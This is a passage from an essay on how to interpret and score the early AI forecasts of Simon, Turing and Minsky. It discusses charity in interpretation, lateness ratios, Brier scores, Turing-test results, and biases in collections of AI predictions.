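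Forecasts are also hard to read charitably because nobody knows at the time whether they will come true. A charitable listener in November 1957 who expected a computer to become chess champion would have taken Simon at his word. Ten years later, she would have looked for another meaning that made his statement true. But Simon's meaning can't have changed because a deadline passed, so an interpreter has to work from what people knew when he spoke.

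Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, which he proposed in a 1973 article, handles this better. Grandy wanted interpreters to attribute beliefs that make sense as a human response to the speaker's situation. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him isn't a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. A philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Under the principle of charity, an interpreter would take Paul to mean the man in the garden, because that makes his statement true. Grandy thought it better to credit Paul with "an explicable falsehood than a mysterious truth". Davidson also came to accept that an interpreter should attribute mistakes to people when the interpreter can explain them.

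The question then becomes what Simon could reasonably have believed in 1957. Chess programs had gone from beating a beginner on a small board to playing passable amateur games on a full one in about a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this was one step of nine between a beginner and the world champion. Simon's date depends on how much harder each step is than the last:

- If every step takes a year, a computer becomes champion in 1965.
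- If each step takes a fifth longer than the one before, the total is about 21 years and the date is 1977.
- If each takes a third longer, the total is about 37 years and the date is 1993.

Simon had seen only one step, so he couldn't have known which of the three to expect. A cautious person would have given each some probability, and might have given the ten-year date less than an even chance. Newell's 1955 warning was another reason for caution. But Simon's recent successes gave him some excuse for expecting the pace to continue.

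He had other reasons as well. Muehlhauser quotes Feigenbaum and McCorduck, who recall that the young AI researchers believed great chess depended on the same principles as all other intelligent behaviour. Anyone who believed this could count every success in logic as progress towards the chess title. Dreyfus reports that in 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon repeated the predictions about music and theorems and wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from existing programs. That passage doesn't repeat the chess prediction, but it shows how they reasoned.

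Optimism about AI could seem reasonable at the time. In 1963 Claude Shannon wrote that prophecies about technology were "more often than not" far too conservative, because people extend a straight line while technology grows exponentially. He expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, although he suspected that tasks like recognising patterns would need a new type of computer. Armstrong and colleagues discuss the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which Simon and Newell attended. They call its forecast of rapid progress wildly inaccurate, but think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available.

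Under the principle of humanity, then, we read Simon as believing his chess prediction and being wrong for understandable reasons. This doesn't make the prediction a good one, but we don't need a hidden meaning to make sense of it.

### Candour and genre

Readers often interpret a prediction as rhetoric out of kindness, to spare a great scientist a silly mistake, but this can make the scientist look worse. If Simon didn't expect his predictions to come true, he misled his audience. He and Newell also defended the predictions in print when Bellman attacked them. Most scientists would rather be known for one bad forecast than for saying things they didn't believe. Papert thought it outrageous to accuse Simon of "even the most indirect degree of cheating", yet defending Simon by saying he only meant to provoke comes close to that accusation.

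The programmatic reading is less exposed to this objection, since a date announced openly as a goal misleads nobody.

Defenders of the provocative reading can reply that nobody was misled, because the audience knew what kind of speech it was hearing. When a football manager tells supporters that the team will win the cup this year, no one accuses him of lying if the team loses. Perhaps a visionary after-dinner speech works the same way. Simon's listeners might have taken "ten years" to mean "sooner than you think", and he might have known that they would.

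This reply requires speakers and listeners to share a habit of discounting forecasts, which takes time to form. Football supporters have formed one by listening to hundreds of managers. In November 1957 the phrase "artificial intelligence" was about two years old, and hardly anyone had heard enough dated forecasts about it to know how much to discount them. The reply is more plausible for later decades. If listeners had learned to discount by then, speakers would have had to promise more each time to make the same impression, which would help to explain Winston's "ever-increasing exaggeration".

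The chess date is also defensible only if the diners discounted it heavily. Diners who doubled every forecast they heard would have expected a computer champion by 1977, which was still twenty years early, so they would have had to multiply the forecast by four to get the date right.

The known reactions don't suggest that people discounted the predictions at all. Bellman, who belonged to the profession Simon was addressing, complained that they were wrong, which suggests he took them literally. Dreyfus reports that a Russian cyberneticist called the ten-year estimate "conservative", and that Fred Gruenberger at RAND thought a world champion wasn't ambitious enough and wanted a program that played better than any man could. These people knew about computers and should have recognised any professional convention of discounting such predictions. They are a biased sample, though, because someone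 who privately discounted the chess prediction would have left no record.

In his reply to Dreyfus, Papert says he once joked about a robot that would play ping-pong. By his account, the story spread, people credited it to Minsky, and repeated denials failed to stop it. In September 1967, Dreyfus explained in the *Review of Metaphysics* that a computer couldn't move a mechanical arm fast enough to hit the ball.

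## How the choice of reading changes the track record

Critics have argued mostly about whether Turing, Simon and Minsky were really forecasting. Scoring their dates also requires a criterion for deciding whether each prediction came true on time, and the choice of criterion can change the score as much as the choice between a literal and a rhetorical reading.

### When the predicted events happened

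Chess has the clearest date. Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in May 1997, 39.5 years after Simon's speech. The lateness ratio is the time an event took divided by the time predicted, so for chess it is 39.5/10, or 3.95. Nearly everyone uses 1997, although Deep Blue never held the title that Simon specified.

Turing's forecast for 2000 could be counted as fulfilled on several dates. One is June 2014, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges at the London contest by posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy. The judges were right about 67% of the time, just inside Turing's limit of 70%. On this reading the forecast took 64 years to come true instead of 50, a lateness ratio of 1.3. Judges may have excused odd English and gaps in knowledge because they thought they were talking to a foreign child, but Turing had allowed the machine to use tricks.

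*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a much clearer result. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. Over 1,023 games they tested several programs, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen first released these results in 2025, which gives a ratio of 75/50, or 1.5. They later ran fifteen-minute games with GPT-5, which interrogators also took for the human at least 50% of the time.

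When GPT-4.5 was tested without the persona, undergraduates identified the human 72% of the time and online workers 58% of the time. Whether this version fulfilled Turing's forecast depends on which group better represents his "average interrogator".

The experiment also counts against Shieber's suggestion that ELIZA had managed Turing's task in the 1960s. When the machine was ELIZA, interrogators were right 77% of the time, slightly above Turing's limit of 70%. But these interrogators lived in the 2020s, and someone in 1966 who had never met a chatbot might have done worse.

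A scorer who accepts a two-player game, in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human, could choose 2023. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games and real people in 66%. A judge who met equal numbers of each would be right about 58% of the time. In a larger two-player game described in *Who are you?* (2026), with more than 1.5 million players and two-minute chats, players were right 60% of the time when their partner was a bot. Two-player games are easier for the machine because the judge has no human to compare it with. In three-player tests of older language models, interrogators picked out the machine more than 90% of the time, so 2025 is the better date for the game Turing described.

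Turing's other date now looks too pessimistic. He thought a machine would not stand a chance in a game with no questions barred until 2052 at the earliest. In May 2026, for *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), 36 people in Finland questioned ChatGPT 5.2 and another person in Finnish, about anything they liked, for 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count. Each judge asked only five or so questions, so a determined examiner might do better, but the machine clearly stood a chance 26 years before Turing's earliest date.

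It is hardest to say when Simon's theorem prediction was fulfilled. A program guided by mathematicians derived SAM's lemma before the 1967 deadline. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, putting the ratio at 3.9. But Simon said that a computer would "discover and prove" the theorem. If the computer must also think of the theorem, the Robbins proof doesn't count, because a human mathematician had proposed the conjecture long before.

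A computer had met Simon's own loose standard for music, that musicians find a piece interesting, before he made his prediction. His original wording requires critics to see considerable aesthetic value in the music. A computer may have met that standard in the 1990s, when some listeners mistook pieces by David Cope's program EMI for real Bach, although their mistake doesn't quite show that they valued the music.

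Most psychological theories are still not programs. If theories that merely describe the mind as an information processor count, the prediction perhaps came true by about 1991, when Simon called that label faddish.

Simon's "any work that a man can do" remains unfulfilled in late 2026. AI can do much of the work that people do at a screen, but no machine can rewire an old house or look after a ward of patients overnight. Minsky's "substantially solved" is closer to being fulfilled. He expected few compartments of intellect to remain outside the machine's realm, and a scorer who considers mathematics, programming, games and language could say that this happened by about 2026. A scorer who requires a machine to learn an unfamiliar job over several months and then do it reliably without supervision would say the problem is still open.

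| Prediction | What counts as the event | Date | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion (Simon, 1957) | A computer beats the champion | 1997 | 3.95 |
| Important theorem (Simon, 1957) | SAM's lemma | Mid-1960s | Below 1 |
| Important theorem | Robbins conjecture | 1996 | 3.9 |
| Valued music (Simon, 1957) | Musicians find it interesting | Already met | 0 |
| Valued music | Critics find considerable value in it | 1990s at the earliest | About 4 or more |
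| Psychology (Simon, 1957) | Most theories describe information processing | About 1991 | 3.4 |
| Psychology | Most theories are programs | Not yet | Above 6.9 |
| Imitation game (Turing, 1950) | Goostman's five-minute games | 2014 | 1.3 |
| Imitation game | GPT-4.5 in the three-player game | 2025 | 1.5 |
| Any work (Simon, 1960) | Machines can do every job | Not yet | Above 3.3 |
| AI substantially solved (Minsky, 1967) | Machines handle most intellectual work | About 2026 | 2.0 to 2.4 |

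If Simon meant his date literally, the theorem prediction is either a success or a miss of about 29 years, depending on what counts as an "important" theorem. Reading the date as a provocation would only remove the prediction from the record.

The ratio also makes predictions with distant dates look more accurate. Turing was 25 years late and Simon was 29.5 years late about chess, but Simon's ratio is more than twice as high because he allowed only ten years. A funder who needs to know how long to keep paying might care more about the delay in years than the ratio.

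These difficulties are common in old forecasts. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined how well people predict things ten or more years ahead. It found the track record hard to learn from, partly because forecasters had been so vague. Muehlhauser could work with a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But he asked whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would fulfil a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000.

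### Scoring Simon's confidence

Unlike lateness ratios, the Brier score accounts for how sure the forecaster was. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For several predictions, the score is the average of these squared differences. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

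Suppose Simon gave each of his four 1957 predictions a 90% chance. If none came true in time, each scores (0.9 − 0)², and his average is 0.81, which is dreadful. On his own count, three came true and only chess failed:

(3 × 0.1² + 0.9²) / 4 = (0.03 + 0.81) / 4 = 0.21.

This is slightly better than answering 50% every time. So Simon could be a terrible forecaster or a passable one, depending on who judges the music, the theorem and the psychology.

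However, Simon never gave a probability, and the 90% comes entirely from the scorer. A different guess can change the result a great deal:

| Predictions that came true by 1967 | Score at 60% each | Score at 90% each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| One (the theorem) | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Three (Simon's count) | 0.21 | 0.21 |

If Simon's own count is right, 75% of his predictions came true, and he gets the same score whether he was 60% or 90% sure of them, because both figures are equally far from 75%. If none came true, assuming he was 90% sure rather than 60% more than doubles his penalty. A critic who already thinks Simon was wildly overconfident, and so assumes 90%, will get a score that seems to confirm that view.

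The Brier score works well when forecasters choose their own probabilities, because it gives them a reason to be honest. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely can expect a score of 0.24 if he says 60%, and a worse score of 0.33 if he says 90%. Simon had no such reason to choose a number carefully, since nobody was going to score him this way. Muehlhauser found the same problem in most of the long-range forecasts he looked at, which either lacked probabilities or used words like "possibly".

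A scorer who mistook the 70% in Turing's forecast for his confidence would give him a meaningless Brier score of 0.7², or 0.49, for missing the year 2000.

### Scoring goals and provocations

On the programmatic reading, a dated prediction comes with a condition. If nobody meets the condition, the forecast is void and a scorer leaves it out. If Simon's chess prediction depended on a huge increase in effort, which never came, only his other three predictions count. By his own count all three came true, and at 90% each his Brier score is 0.01, which is almost perfect. The same speech can therefore receive a score of 0.81, 0.21 or 0.01. The 0.01 depends on judging three predictions by a generous criterion and adding a condition to the fourth that Simon did not state.

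If none of the other three came true, voiding chess doesn't help him at all, and his average stays at 0.81.

Turing's forecast does mention equipment, namely computers that could store about a billion binary digits. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a 2026 web page, treats this as a condition and points out that the memory arrived long before the performance did. On that reading, the forecast counts, and it failed in 2000. A scorer could also read the billion digits as part of the description of the machine. LLaMa-3.1-405B, another of the models that Jones and Bergen tested, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion digits, some 6,500 times Turing's figure. If the machine has to fit in the memory he described, Jones and Bergen's experiment doesn't show that anyone has fulfilled his forecast.

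The programmatic reading doesn't always excuse a failed prediction. Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions about AI into four types, including timelines, which give dates for particular achievements, and plans, which claim that a certain course of action would succeed. They class Turing's prediction as a timeline and the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop as a plan. The workshop's organisers thought that ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance in a summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Because the workshop took place, at least roughly meeting the organisers' own condition, Armstrong and colleagues could judge that the plan had failed.

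A date meant only as a provocation gets no score. Its cell in a spreadsheet has to stay blank rather than hold a 0, because a Brier score of 0 is perfect. We could still ask whether the provocation worked, for example by counting the philosophers who changed their minds, but that would not measure the author's forecasting skill.

### What the forecast collections count

The best-known collection of AI forecasts began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Two researchers there searched the literature and found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a timeline. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reduced each of the 95 to the year in which its author expected human-level AI. This requires reading every prediction literally, because a date given as a goal or a provocation is not a year in which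 the author expected human-level AI.

Even then, Armstrong had to interpret the wording. If an author gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so three to eight years from 1970 would become 1975. He had to decide case by case whether "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. Simon's "within twenty years" in 1960 gives 1980 if read as an end date but 1970 if read as a range, and the earlier date would double his lateness ratio.

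Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts did no better than non-experts, and that both groups most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, worked out that the comparison between the groups was mistaken because Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Both men agreed with her. Some people, including I. J. Good, had entries in both groups, and the expert group included Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who published the quotation that Minsky denied.

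Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, later cut the collection to 65 forecasts. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, staff removed duplicates, survey summaries, entries that weren't about general AI, and repeated predictions that one person had made within ten years. They also replaced best-guess dates with the first year by which the author's words implied that AI was more likely than not. The new measure suits "within twenty years" better, since someone who says that commits only to the end of the period.

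Muehlhauser attributed 5 of the 65 forecasts in his 2016 study to the earliest AI scientists, writing before 1971; 18 to a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s; and 23 to people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Together, these three groups made 46 of the forecasts, or about 70%. He concluded that the collection was too narrow, and probably too biased, for its patterns to support strong conclusions.

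Removing the five early scientists would barely change the overall picture. If all five gave shorter horizons than the median forecaster, the median would move up by only two or three places in a list of 65. Removing them would matter much more for the claim that early forecasters were unusually optimistic. AI Impacts bases this claim on six forecasts from before 1980, all shorter than the median of 30 years. If early and late forecasters were alike, each would have an even chance of falling below the median, and the probability that all six did so would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. Muehlhauser's five are presumably among the six, and the sixth is probably an early forecast by Hans Moravec. If we treat two of the founders' dates as rhetoric, four forecasts remain and the probability rises to 6%. If we remove all five, one forecast remains and the probability is 50%, so the data no longer support the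 claim.

A larger body of evidence does not depend on the founders' predictions. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the original collection held only eleven other predictions from before 1980, while the 1972 survey that Michie reported had 63 respondents. Their median answer was fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys. Nearly 60% of them chose fifty years or less, and those dates have now passed. The founders' dates are famous partly because they were more optimistic than those of their colleagues.

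People who volunteer a forecast also tend to give earlier dates than people who answer a survey. AI Impacts estimates the difference at about a decade, and suggests it arises because people like to advertise their more surprising opinions. The volunteered forecasts can still be sincere, since someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write an article about it than someone who expects it in eighty.

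Muehlhauser came to a similarly mixed view of the whole period. He concluded that the early hype was real and that some founders did seem to expect something like human-level AI within a couple of decades, but that sceptical scientists may have written less about timing. After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and he thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems. He found only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. He thought that if he had investigated the field in the 1960s, with fewer than 15 hours of reading and mostly optimists to talk to, he might well have believed them, but that with more than 40 hours he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce.

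Lists of failed forecasts make past researchers look even more impatient. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that such lists leave out forecasts whose dates have not yet passed, which tend to be the longer ones. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. If there is still no AI at the end of 2010, three of the ten-year forecasts have failed, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failed forecasts average about 17 years, while the full set averages 20.

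### Excusing only the misses

Readers who know how a prediction turned out can easily choose the reading that suits them. Suppose someone makes ten dated predictions and four come true. If a biographer dismisses four of the misses as rhetoric, six predictions remain and the success rate rises from 40% to 67%. The biographer may have a good argument for each of the four. The bias comes from looking for such arguments only among the failures, when some of the successful predictions may have been rhetoric too.

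A hostile collector can instead keep only the misses. Keenable includes only predictions by named people that had failed by 28 August 2026, one per person. Its 29 entries have a success rate of zero by design. The list may be interesting as history, but nobody can use it to estimate how often AI forecasters are right.

The remedy is to settle the rules before looking at outcomes. Armstrong recommended this when he released the original data. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he encourages readers to make their own estimates from a version without his figures, and to decide in advance which criteria they will use. Armstrong and colleagues add that a scorer should attend only to the prediction as written at the time, because people unconsciously edit their memories to make themselves right. For the early AI dates, a reasonable coding rule would be:

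- Treat a dated statement as a forecast unless the original text states a condition or calls the date a goal.
- Write down a generous and a demanding criterion for the event, and report the result under both.
- Use a probability only if the author gave one, and otherwise show the scores for a range, such as 55% to 95%.
- Score a quotation separately if its supposed author promptly denied it.

We already know what happened in chess, so it is too late to apply this rule strictly to Simon. A scorer could come close by removing the names, replacing "chess champion" with a neutral phrase, and mixing Simon's sentence with predictions from the 1960s, including some that came true. Other people would then decide which sentences were forecasts. If they classed Simon's as a forecast, that classification should stand even though the prediction failed.

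Under this rule, Turing's forecast for 2000, Simon's predictions and Minsky's "within a generation" forecast all stay in the record, and the *Life* quotation goes on a separate list. The rule would also keep sceptics' remarks about existing programs from being counted as forecasts. Keenable lists Dreyfus as having argued that computers could not play competent chess, but his best-known sentence on the subject described the programs of 1965.

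### The old misses in current arguments

People now use the founders' dates mainly to cast doubt on newer ones. Boys Who Cried AI, the website that publishes the AGIRecord entries, lists 34 predictions, starting with Simon, Good and Minsky and running to 2026. The list includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The site's editors class 14 of the predictions as open and 20 as closed, and they mark all 20 closed ones as incorrect. Four of those 20 are by Simon and Minsky, and without them the other 16 would still all be marked incorrect.

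The site reads every prediction literally, even where the wording doesn't support it. Its page *Marvin Minsky* counts the *Life* quotation as a miss and doesn't mention the denial. The site also lists a 2016 statement by Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook as a failed prediction. The statement begins "One of our goals for the next five to ten years", so its date is programmatic by the coding rule above. The missed date shows that Facebook didn't reach its goal, which is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that Zuckerberg had expected to reach it.

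The site's editors sometimes supply the deadline as well. In 2023 Altman said that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop", without saying when, and the entry sets a deadline of 2026. In Sydney in May 2026, he said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how soon entry-level office jobs would disappear. He thought he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, two questions that Simon had also separated in 1960.

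*Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an appendix to an online course, also reads Simon and Minsky literally. Its stated purpose is to help students calibrate their expectations of current forecasts, but the result depends heavily on which old forecast they choose. In 2026 Hassabis predicted human-level AI for "maybe around 2030, plus or minus a year". If students multiply his four years by Simon's ratio of about 4 for chess, they get about 16 years, or 2042. With Turing's ratio of 1.5 they get six years, or 2032. Students who think the founders were only being provocative have no ratio to apply.

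Keenable is more careful. The page says that it grades only "the stated deadline and scope" and doesn't allege deception or incompetence. It reads the predictions literally only to score them, and leaves open what the forecasters privately believed. The page also notes that Minsky disputed the *Life* quotation, although elsewhere Keenable reports the same forecast simply as unmet.

Some current forecasts raise the same problems of wording. Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. *2025 in AI predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the date literally but complains that the phrasing might lead readers to expect Nobel-level discoveries. The post interprets the forecast as promising only that AI could do tasks that would take a prizewinner hours, days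 or perhaps weeks.
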